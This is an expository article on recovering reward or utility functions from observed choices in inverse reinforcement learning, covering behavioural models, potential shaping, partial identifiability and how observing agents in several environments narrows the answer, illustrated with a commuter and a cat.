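# Identifying an agent's utility function from its choices in inverse reinforcement learning

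## What does it mean to recover a utility function from choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. An observer watches the choices of a person, animal, firm or machine, assumes that they serve some goal, and looks for a numerical description of that goal (a reward function or a utility function) that would explain them. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward and looks for good behaviour. Biologists have used the inverse method to study animals, and engineers use it to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. One difficulty, as Skalse and Abate (2024) put it informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so the same behaviour can have several explanations.

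### A commuter's choices

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choices. Suppose a commuter goes to work each morning by bicycle or by bus. The *state* is what matters about the morning: whether it is raining and whether the bicycle is in good order. The *actions* are cycling and taking the bus. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each state tomorrow, given today's state and action. Riding in the rain makes a rusty chain more likely, while leaving the bicycle at home allows time for a repair. The weather is an *exogenous variable* because neither action affects it. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much tomorrow counts relative to today. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up the environment.

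The *reward function* $f(s,a)$ adds what the commuter cares about, as a number for each state $s$ and action $a$. A dry ride might earn 3, the bus 1 and a wet ride 0. The agent pursues the *discounted return*, the sum over days

$$f(s_0,a_0) + \gamma f(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 f(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 every day for ever has a return of 10. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *value function* $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onward under its policy. It helps to have a symbol for the long-run worth of a single action:

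$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The formula has two parts, today's reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

Much of the difficulty comes from telling those two parts apart. Suppose the commuter always takes the bus in the rain. They may hate getting wet, which affects today's reward, or they may not mind the rain but dread a rusty chain, which affects future reward. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the reason. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of the field.

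### The inverse problem and where it came from

The inverse problem takes the environment and the policy as known and asks for the reward function.

Economists and engineers studied versions of this problem long before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In economics, the study of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in the 1930s, infers a consumer's preferences from purchases. Its main result is Afriat's theorem of 1967, but as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering Utility*, this literature mostly tests whether purchases are consistent with rational choice and has done less to recover the preferences behind them. In control engineering, Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took a given control law and looked for every performance index (measure of success) that the law would optimise. He solved the problem for a restricted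 class of linear systems with quadratic losses. Economists went on to study sequences of choices in the 1970s and 1980s. Russell (1998) posed the question in machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and gives three algorithms for choosing among them. Ng and Russell called the existence of many such rewards "degeneracy", and addressed it with a heuristic that prefers the reward under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

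### Two models of how the agent chooses

Inferring reward from behaviour requires assuming some link between them, called a *behavioural model*. Two such models dominate the theory.

An *optimal agent* takes the action with the highest $Q$ in every state, so it typically always takes the same action in a given state. The observer then learns which action has the highest $Q$, but not by how much. This reveals very little about the reward, as Cao and colleagues show with some degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but don't explain what the agent wants. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the agent's. A reward of one for the observed action in each state and zero for any other also makes the agent's behaviour optimal.

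An *entropy-regularised agent* picks better actions more often, without always picking the best. Formally, it maximises the discounted return plus a bonus for variety: each day it earns an extra $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy in that state, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. The best policy for such an agent has the *softmax* form

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)},$$

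with the future bonuses now counted inside $Q$. If cycling has a long-run value of 2, the bus 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the commuter cycles on about 73% of such mornings. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the figure rises to 88%, and at $\lambda = 2$ it falls to 62%. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero the agent turns into the optimal one.

This second model gives the observer far more to work with. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

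$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'),$$

so the frequencies of two actions show how far apart their long-run values are, as well as which is larger. What they show, though, is a gap in $Q$, and $Q$ mixes present with future. The observer can still shift reward between today and tomorrow in a way that changes no frequency, an operation called potential shaping.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey comparing the economic and machine-learning literatures, describes two explanations for why an agent's choices might follow the softmax formula. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent directly values mixing its actions, though Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person should care about the entropy, or randomness, of a policy. Economists instead assume that the commuter always takes the best option but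 knows things the observer does not, such as a sore knee or a neighbour's offer of a lift. If these hidden influences add to the reward and are drawn independently each day from a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, the choices look random to the observer and their frequencies follow the softmax formula exactly. The mathematics of identification is therefore the same under both explanations.

Both models are simplifications. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic behavioural model can be free of error, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions in psychology and decision science.

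### Identifiability is about unlimited data

An observer may be unable to find the reward because there are too few observations, or because the observations are of a kind that could never identify it.

The first problem shrinks as the observer collects more data. To estimate the policy, the observer calculates how often the agent has chosen each action in each state, such as the fraction of rainy mornings on which the commuter cycled. Cao and colleagues note that this fraction converges to the true probability as long as every state keeps recurring. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities in the same way, provided the agent also keeps trying every action, which an entropy-regularised agent does.

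*Identifiability* concerns whether the reward can be determined once the policy is known exactly. Rawat and Rust describe a mapping from each combination of reward, transition probabilities and discount factor to a policy, and ask whether it can be inverted to find a single combination behind each policy. When the environment is known, the reward is identifiable if no two different rewards produce the same policy. A particular feature of the reward is identifiable if all the rewards that fit the policy agree on it. If the data rule out some rewards but many still fit, the reward is *partially identifiable*. For example, if the observer allows the reward to be any function of state and action, no number of rainy mornings will distinguish dislike of rain from dislike of rust in the two commuters on the bus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for entropy-regularised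 agents in general, the ambiguity stays the same however rich the data.

Theorists often treat the policy as known exactly, to see what ambiguity remains under the best conditions. In practice the policy has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate carry over into the reconstructed reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats controlling these errors as a separate problem.

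Identifiability does not guarantee success either. Chambers and colleagues show that even when exactly one utility function of a given form represents an agent's preferences, functions fitted to larger and larger finite sets of choices can converge to the wrong one, even though each agrees with all the choices seen so far. For choices over sums of money, it is safe to assume that an option that pays more in every circumstance is better. They show that this assumption is enough, in the models they study, to make the fitted utilities converge to the true one.

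### Ambiguities that do no harm

Some of the ambiguity in a utility function recovered from choices does not matter. Suppose a traveller ranks the train above the bus and the bus above walking. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Choices among outcomes that involve no risk determine a utility function only up to an increasing transformation, which means the numbers can change as long as their order stays the same. Economists call such a utility function *ordinal*.

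Choices between gambles reveal more about utilities than choices between certain outcomes. The traveller might be offered either the bus for certain or a coin toss between the train and walking. If the train, the bus and walking have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as the bus, and the traveller is indifferent. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1, the toss has an expected utility of 50.5, and the traveller takes it. The two sets of utilities rank the three options identically but predict different choices when gambles are offered. If an agent maximises expected utility, its choices over all possible gambles determine its utility function except for scale and origin, so $u$ and $\alpha u + \beta$, with $\alpha$ positive, are interchangeable. This is called *cardinal* utility. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in scale and origin.

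In a Markov decision process, the discounted sum of rewards serves as the utility, and similar transformations leave the agent's choices unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and changes no decision. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change what an optimal agent does. An entropy-regularised agent keeps the same policy only if $\lambda$ is multiplied by the same number, so an observer who knows $\lambda$ also knows the scale of the rewards.

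These ambiguities in scale and origin are harmless because they do not affect what the agent would choose in this or any other environment. Potential shaping does not guarantee this. Scale and origin do matter when adding one person's utility to another's, because their choices do not establish a common unit.

### Conditional, comprehensive and interdependent utility

People care about many things they are not currently choosing. Let $x$ be what the agent chooses and $z$ be everything else that matters to it.

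*Conditional utility* ranks the options $x$ with $z$ held at a given value. For example, a tenant halfway through a lease decides how much to spend on food and clothes, taking the flat as settled. *Conditional Demand Functions and Consumption Theory* (1969) analyses consumers whose allotment of one good is already fixed, and finds that their demand for the other goods meets all the requirements of ordinary demand as long as the allotment stays the same. An observer therefore could not tell from the tenant's spending on food and clothes that the choice of flat had been left out.

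*Comprehensive utility* ranks whole situations, $x$ and $z$ together. It covers the tenant's preference between the present flat with good food and a larger flat with plainer food. In economics, *Comparative Statics of Less Neoclassical Agents* (1978) makes much the same distinction for prices. It calls a consumer's preferences over quantities at a fixed set of prices conditional, and preferences over combinations of quantities and prices unconditional.

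*Interdependent utility* depends on the consumption, rewards or utility of other agents. For example, a grandmother's own week may go better when her grandchildren are well. Villin and Dimitrakakis, who study inverse reinforcement learning with several agents, model it by letting each agent weigh its own welfare against that of the others. Interdependent utility can overlap with either of the other two kinds, because the grandchildren's welfare may be something the grandmother can affect (part of $x$) or something she cannot (part of $z$).

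A learner may need the comprehensive utility function even when the conditional one accounts for the choices it observes, because the conditional one can leave out part of the agent's welfare. For example, statisticians use household purchases to estimate equivalence scales, which measure how much more income a larger household needs to be as well off as a smaller one. *The welfare interpretation of consumer equivalence scales* objects that these scales measure what children cost but leave out their benefits. Many parents chose to have children, so for them the benefits presumably outweighed the cost. The spending of parents with two children reflects their utility conditional on having two children. If we treated that as their total welfare, we would wrongly conclude that having children had only made them worse off.

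Similarly, a learner that observes the commuter on a thousand rainy mornings may learn how the commuter likes to travel in the rain, but not how much of a pay cut the commuter would accept for a job in a drier city. That question is about comprehensive utility, and it becomes pressing as soon as the learner, or somebody who relies on the learner, can change $z$.

### Imitating, predicting and serving

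How much of the utility function an observer needs depends on what it is for.

For *imitation*, the aim is to act as well as the agent does in the same environment. This doesn't require the true reward, since any reward that leads to the right behaviour will do. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

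To predict an agent's behaviour in a new setting, a utility function must do more than fit the choices already observed. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines a candidate utility as predictive in a new process if it leads to the same optimal policies there as the agent's true utility. Some candidates that perfectly fit the old behaviour fail this test when the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Economists care about prediction because governments want to know the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has rarely varied the rate, so past data offer little direct guidance on a cut. The researchers estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the car market under other taxes. In the simulations,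 a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

The claim that citizens would be better off already falls under the aim of *serving* the agent's interests. For this aim, the inferred utility has to be right about what is good for the agent, and predicting its behaviour correctly may not be enough. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this aim as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not initially know what that reward is. The model assumes that the human has a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) disputes this, arguing that if some human values are truly incommensurable, no single "true" utility function exists. Even if one does, a helper can usually change things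 that the person being helped had to take as given, and a conditional utility is a poor guide to those changes.

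## How much does behaviour in one environment reveal?

Suppose an observer knows an agent's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly. How much the observer can infer about the reward function then depends mainly on whether the agent always takes the best action or only tends to.

### An optimal agent reveals inequalities

An observer of an optimal agent cannot rule out a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, or many other rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell describe all the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour when the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. In that case, the agent's action affects which state comes next but not the immediate reward. Oh shows in a set of lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, the expected value of the next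 state is at least as high under the chosen action as under any other.

The values themselves follow from the reward and the policy. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ the matrix when it takes action $a$ everywhere. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The condition becomes

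$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

with one inequality for each state.

Behaviour in one environment can reveal very little about an agent's rewards. Suppose a cat lives in two rooms, A and B, and every hour it either stays where it is or switches rooms. Its discount factor is 0.9, and it acts optimally by switching when it is in A and staying when it is in B. Then $V(B) = 10R(B)$ and $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$, and the condition $V(B) \ge V(A)$ reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. An observer can learn nothing more about the rewards, however long they watch. B may be slightly warmer than A, or A may be unbearable. Ng and Russell's heuristic for choosing among the remaining rewards would select the largest gap between the rooms that the analyst allows, but every gap that satisfies the inequality fits the cat's behaviour equally well.

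If the reward can depend on the action as well as the room, there are four unknown numbers and still only two inequalities. For example, the behaviour is consistent with a reward of 0 for both actions that lead to B and any negative rewards for the two actions that lead to A.

### Noisy choice turns the inequalities into equations

An entropy-regularised agent gives the observer equations to work with. For such an agent, the value of a state is a smoothed maximum of the long-run values of its actions:

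$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right).$$

This is never below the best $Q$ in the state, and with $k$ actions it is never more than $\lambda \log k$ above it.

Cao and colleagues use this formula to work backwards from the policy to the reward. The sum in it is also the denominator of the softmax formula, so that denominator equals $\exp(V(s)/\lambda)$ and the policy simplifies to

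$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Taking logarithms gives $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Now write out $Q(s,a)$ in full and solve for the reward:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s') + V(s).$$

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $V$. With the value function in hand, the observer could calculate the reward exactly.

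One might hope that the policy at least rules out some value functions. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that it rules out none. Take any function $v$ of the state and define a reward by

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s).$$

An agent with this reward follows exactly the policy $\pi$, and its value function is $v$.

To check this, suppose for the moment that $v$ is the value of tomorrow's states. Adding the discounted value of the next state to the reward cancels the middle term, so $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$. Putting this into the smoothed maximum gives

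$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a|s)\exp\left(v(s)/\lambda\right) = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities in each state add up to one. So $v$ satisfies the equation that a value function has to satisfy.

Only $v$ satisfies the equation. Suppose $V$ also satisfies it, and let $d$ be the largest value of $V - v$ over all states. The two functions can differ in a state only through the values they assign to the next state, which the agent discounts by $\gamma$, so $d \le \gamma d$. Since $\gamma$ is less than one, $d$ cannot be positive. The same argument applies with $V$ and $v$ exchanged, so the two functions are equal. The softmax formula then returns the policy $\pi$.

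Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves $nk - n(k-1) = n$ numbers free, which are the values of $v$ in each state. The commuter of the previous section has four states (wet or dry, bicycle in good order or not) and two actions, so the observer has only four independent numbers from which to determine eight. With more actions, the free numbers would be a smaller share of the total, but there would still be four.

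One of the $n$ degrees of freedom is harmless, because giving $v$ the same value in every state only adds the same constant to every reward. The other $n-1$ involve real differences in what the agent wants.

Economists reached the same result first, in different terms. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces it to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar on dynamic discrete choice, an economic model in which hidden influences make choices look random. Cao and colleagues find the same ambiguity in tasks that end on a fixed date, as long as the reward may change over time. The observer can then choose a separate function $v$ for every date before the last.

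### The cat's reasons

Now suppose the cat is an entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$. Whichever room it is in, 80% of the time it chooses the action that leads to B. The table gives the rewards that follow from three choices of $v$, each written as the value of A followed by the value of B.

| Room and action | Frequency | $v = (0, 0)$ | $v = (10, 0)$ | $v = (0, 10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
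| A, switch | 80% | −0.22 | 9.78 | −9.22 |
| A, stay | 20% | −1.61 | −0.61 | −1.61 |
| B, stay | 80% | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| B, switch | 20% | −1.61 | −10.61 | 8.39 |

With $v = (0,0)$, the rewards are the logarithms of the frequencies. Both rooms have the same value, so the future doesn't affect the cat's choice, and it mildly prefers the action that leads to B. With $v = (10,0)$, the cat gets a large positive reward for walking from A to B and a large negative one for walking back. With $v = (0,10)$, its immediate rewards in both rooms favour the action that leads to A, but it still usually heads for B.

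All three cats behave identically because their choices depend on the sum of today's reward and the discounted value of the room they will be in next. When the cat with $v = (10,0)$ is in A, switching gives a reward of 9.78 and leads to a room with value 0, for a total of 9.78. Staying gives a reward of −0.61 and keeps the cat in a room with value 10, or 9 after discounting, for a total of 8.39. The gap is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, which produces four-to-one odds in favour of switching. For the cat with $v = (0,0)$, the totals are −0.22 and −1.61, so the gap is also 1.39, but all of it comes from today's reward. An observer who sees only the odds cannot tell how much of the gap comes from today's reward and how much from the value of the next room.

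The observer can rule out any reward under which the immediate advantage of the action that leads to B differs between the two rooms, because this advantage is the same in both rooms for every choice of $v$. In the table, it is 1.39 for the first cat, 10.39 for the second and −7.61 for the third.

The reward with $v = (0,0)$ matters in practice because a popular family of algorithms adopts something like it by default. Maximum-entropy methods often assume that the probability of a whole sequence of actions rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming a constant value function, and therefore an agent that doesn't look ahead. The resulting reward belongs to the set, since Theorem 1 allows any $v$. But a researcher who took it for the cat's true reward would conclude that the cat ignores the next hour, even though the evidence fits a far-sighted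 cat equally well.

### Potential shaping

The freedom to choose $v$ has a name in machine learning, where it arose from a practical problem. A robot that earns a reward only on reaching a distant door may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. This can go wrong. If the robot earns a bonus for each step towards the door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect bonuses for ever by pacing to and fro. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. Bonuses with that form are safe. The engineer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds

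$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is potential shaping. Setting $\Phi = -v$ gives the terms that $v$ contributes in Theorem 1, averaged over the next state.

The bonuses don't change how plans from the same starting state compare. Each later state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so the infinite sum comes to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. For the cat, replacing $v = (0,0)$ with $v = (10,0)$ adds 10 to the return of every plan that starts in A. Going to B and staying there rises from −2.23 to 7.77, and staying in A for ever rises from −16.09 to −6.09. The first plan is better by 13.86 under both rewards. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can therefore learn how much better one whole plan is than another from the same starting point, even though they cannot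 learn what any single action is worth to the cat.

Ng and colleagues studied optimal agents. Kang gives a short proof that shaping also leaves choice frequencies unchanged for agents that follow the softmax formula. Shaping changes $Q(s,a)$ by the same amount for every action in a given state, so the differences between actions, which determine the frequencies, stay the same.

### The same policy here, or everywhere?

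Potential shaping preserves optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number, shaping is the only change guaranteed to do this when nothing is known about the environment. Any other change makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

Matching behaviour in one environment is a much weaker requirement. The optimal cat at the start of this section would act the same way whether its reward for staying in A was −1 or −1,000, and shaping cannot change one value into the other while leaving the remaining three numbers the same. Cao and colleagues accordingly note that, when the environment is fixed, shaping does not cover all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. It does for an entropy-regularised agent in a fixed environment, once the reward is averaged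 over next states.

That averaging causes trouble when the environment changes. Suppose somebody shuts the door between the two rooms, so a cat that tries to switch stays where it is. Both actions now lead to the same place, so only the immediate reward can favour one over the other. In room A, the cat with $v = (0,0)$ still tries to switch 80% of the time. The cat with $v = (10,0)$ gains 10.39 by trying and does so more than 99.99% of the time. The cat with $v = (0,10)$ tries about once in two thousand hours. The observer could not tell these cats apart when the door was open but can now do so within a day or two, which is why data from several environments help.

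This result is consistent with what Ng and colleagues proved, even though all three rewards came from shaping, because they attach the bonus to the move the agent actually makes. With $v = (10,0)$, moving from A to B earns an extra 10 and staying in A earns an extra 1. When the door is shut, the cat stays in A whatever it does, so both actions earn the extra 1 and it tries the door 80% of the time, as before. The table instead gives a reward for each room and action. Its entry of 9.78 for switching in A includes the bonus for arriving in B, so the cat still collects that bonus when the shut door keeps it in A.

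### When reward depends on the next state

Skalse and Abate write the reward as $R(s,a,s')$, a function of the state, the action and the next state. In a fixed environment, this form can express no more than $R(s,a)$, because only the reward's average over next states affects the agent's expected return. But two rewards with the same average under one set of transition probabilities can have different averages under another, and $R(s,a,s')$ preserves that difference.

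It also brings a second kind of ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate call *$S'$-redistribution*: any change to the reward that leaves its average unchanged for every state and action. Suppose one wet ride in four leaves the commuter's chain rusty. A reward of −1 for every wet ride has the same average as a reward of −4 for the rides that end in rust and 0 for the others, so the commuter makes the same choices under both. Yet a rustproof chain would be worth something to a commuter with the second reward and nothing to one with the first, at least as far as this part of the reward goes.

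Redistribution also allows any reward for a move that never happens. While the door is open, the cat never ends up in B after choosing to stay in A, so its behaviour is consistent with a reward of a million for that move.

There are now $n^2k$ unknown reward numbers, but the policy still provides only $n(k-1)$ observations. For the cat, that means eight unknowns and two observations, which leaves six free numbers, two from shaping and four from redistribution.

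### Three kinds of agent compared

To compare different agents by the same standard, Skalse and Abate group all the rewards that produce the same policy under a given behavioural model. A use of the reward *tolerates* the ambiguity if every reward in a group gives the same result. Further computation cannot remove the ambiguity, because if two rewards lead to the same $Q$, anything calculated from $Q$ is also the same for both.

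Skalse and Abate apply this to the three behavioural models most common in inverse reinforcement learning: the optimal agent, the *maximum-causal-entropy* agent (their name for the entropy-regularised agent) and the *Boltzmann-rational* agent. The last two both follow a softmax formula, but the Boltzmann-rational agent calculates $Q$ as though it will act perfectly after its current choice, while the maximum-causal-entropy agent allows for its own future randomness. To illustrate why allowing for future randomness might suit people, Skalse and Abate describe a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if every connection works. A traveller who knows they make mistakes may prefer the direct train.

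Despite this difference, for both noisy agents, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. Neither change affects which of two policies has the higher expected return. An observer of either agent can therefore learn the complete ranking of policies in that environment. Skalse and Abate call the remaining ambiguity unproblematic for this purpose, provided that the behavioural model is correct and the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned.

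An optimal agent's behaviour is consistent with a larger set of rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the work of Ng and colleagues by characterising every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. Skalse and Abate call these changes *optimality-preserving transformations*. To construct one, pick any function $\psi$ of the state as the new value function. Then set the average reward of each optimal action so that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals $\psi(s)$, and give every other action any average reward that makes this total less than $\psi(s)$. The choice of $\psi$ is similar to that of $v$ in Theorem 1, but the set of rewards is larger because suboptimal actions can be worse by any amount.

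This freedom means that an observer of an optimal agent usually cannot rank the policies it doesn't follow. Suppose the cat that always heads for B gets a reward of 0 for both actions that lead there. Under one possible reward function, it gets −1 for staying in A and −100 for leaving B. Under another, these two values are swapped. If the cat starts in A, never moving has a return of −10 under the first function and −1,000 under the second, while always switching has a return of about −474 under the first and −5 under the second. Having watched the cat behave optimally would not help someone who had to choose between these two poor plans, perhaps because the best one was unavailable. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards with the same optimal policies but different rankings exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

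Even recovering the optimal policies requires assuming that when several actions are equally good, the agent takes each of them at least occasionally. An agent that always breaks a tie the same way looks just like one with a strict preference, and the learner may then infer a reward under which one of the equally good actions is worse.

In both noisy models, an observer learns more from an agent that makes mistakes than from an optimal one, because how often the agent makes a mistake depends on how much utility it loses by making it. An agent that chose at random one time in ten, regardless of the utility it could lose, would reveal no more than an optimal one.

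### Continuous states and actions

The results so far concern environments with a finite number of states and actions, but a car's position and steering angle vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identification result to very general spaces of states and actions, for entropy-regularised agents in tasks of fixed length. The ambiguity is again potential shaping, except that the reward can also change in any way on sets of states and actions that the agent encounters with probability zero. These include places the agent can never reach from where it starts, and can include single points in a continuous range, such as a speed of exactly 50 kilometres an hour, if the agent has zero probability of travelling at exactly that speed.

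Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these blind spots are the same for all entropy-regularised agents in a given environment, whatever their rewards, because such agents choose every action with some positive probability. The observer can therefore tell where the blind spots are without knowing the reward.

They prove a similar result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, a common simplification in which the learner only has to find the weights. Some changes to the weights alter the reward only by shaping or within the blind spots, and the learner cannot detect them from any amount of data. For example, if one of the features is a shaping term, any weight on it fits the data equally well. These undetectable changes are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher who knows the environment can work out, before collecting any demonstrations, which combinations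 of weights the data could reveal.

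## What further observations or assumptions can narrow the answer?

An observer who watches an entropy-regularised agent in one environment cannot determine the function $v$, which has one free number for each state. The three cats in the previous section behaved identically until somebody shut the door between their rooms. The observer can narrow down $v$ by watching the agent in another setting where the future affects its choices differently, as it did for the cats once the door was shut, or by assuming something about the reward.

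### A second discount factor or environment

Suppose the observer sees the same reward at work twice, first with discount factor $\gamma$ and transition probabilities $T$, and then with $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde T$. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, with its own unknown value function: $v$ in the first setting and $\tilde v$ in the second. The reward is the same in both, so the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

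$$\lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s) = \lambda \log \tilde\pi(a|s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde v(s') + \tilde v(s).$$

With only one policy, $v$ could be any function, but with two, $v$ and some $\tilde v$ must together satisfy these equations. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns.

For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the cat chooses to head away from B 20% of the time under both the reward built from $v = (0,0)$ and the one built from $v = (10,0)$. Suppose a second cat has the same reward but is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. If that reward is the one built from $v = (0,0)$, both rooms still have the same value, so the second cat also chooses to head away from B 20% of the time.

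Under the second reward, the impatient cat's behaviour changes. In room A, switching earns an immediate reward 10.39 higher than staying. Staying leaves the cat in a room worth 10 more than the other, but discounting reduces that difference to 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 5 at 0.5. The overall advantage of switching therefore rises from 1.39 to 5.39, and the impatient cat stays in A only about 0.5% of the time. The reward built from $v = (0,10)$ has the opposite effect, and the impatient cat goes to B only 7% of the time.

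More generally, if $v(A)$ exceeds $v(B)$ by $h$, the impatient cat's log-odds of heading for B are $\log 4 + 0.4h$. Observing how often this cat heads for B is therefore enough to determine $h$, and so the whole reward up to a constant that doesn't affect choices.

The same formula applies to both rooms, so the observer can also check it. If the impatient cat headed for B 99% of the time from A but 80% of the time from B, no single reward would explain both cats. Cao and colleagues show more generally that when two settings differ enough, either no reward fits both policies or only one does, up to a constant.

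They illustrated the result with a randomly generated environment of ten states and five actions. Starting from six random guesses, they searched for a reward that reproduced the policy at a discount factor of 0.95. Each search matched the policy almost perfectly but found the wrong reward. When the searches also had to match the policy at a discount factor of 0.25, they consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

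This method works only if the observer knows both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities, and the reward has stayed the same. Economists often don't know the discount factor and simply assume a value for it, although Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the discount factors and the reward.

### How different must the two settings be?

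Cao and colleagues state their condition in terms of all possible pairs of value functions, which makes it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. Write $T_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, and stack the equations for all $k$ actions:

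$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T_{a_1} & I - \tilde\gamma \tilde T_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T_{a_k} & I - \tilde\gamma \tilde T_{a_k} \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has one row for each equation and one column for each unknown. Its *rank* is the number of equations that remain after discarding those that follow from the others. Adding a constant to every reward changes both value functions without affecting either policy, so the equations can't determine all $2n$ unknowns, and the rank is at most $2n - 1$. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank equals $2n - 1$. For the two cats, $2n - 1$ is 3 and the rank is also 3, so their reward is identifiable up to a constant.

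Two different environments are not always enough. Suppose the observer watches the cat once with the door shut, so that it always stays where it is, and once with a revolving door that always carries it into the other room. The cat's action doesn't affect where it goes in either environment. The observer therefore learns the same thing from both, namely which action the cat prefers in each room, and learns nothing about how the rooms compare, so the rank is 2.

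When only the discount factor changes, the condition simplifies to requiring that the differences between the actions' transition matrices together have rank $n - 1$. This means the agent's actions must affect where it goes in enough independent ways. That is impossible if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the commuter's weather, and then no number of additional environments identifies the reward.

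Without such variables, the condition seems easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, the highest possible, for every pair. They also tested a grid of 100 squares on which an agent's moves sometimes went astray. Changing either how often this happened or the discount factor was enough to identify the reward.

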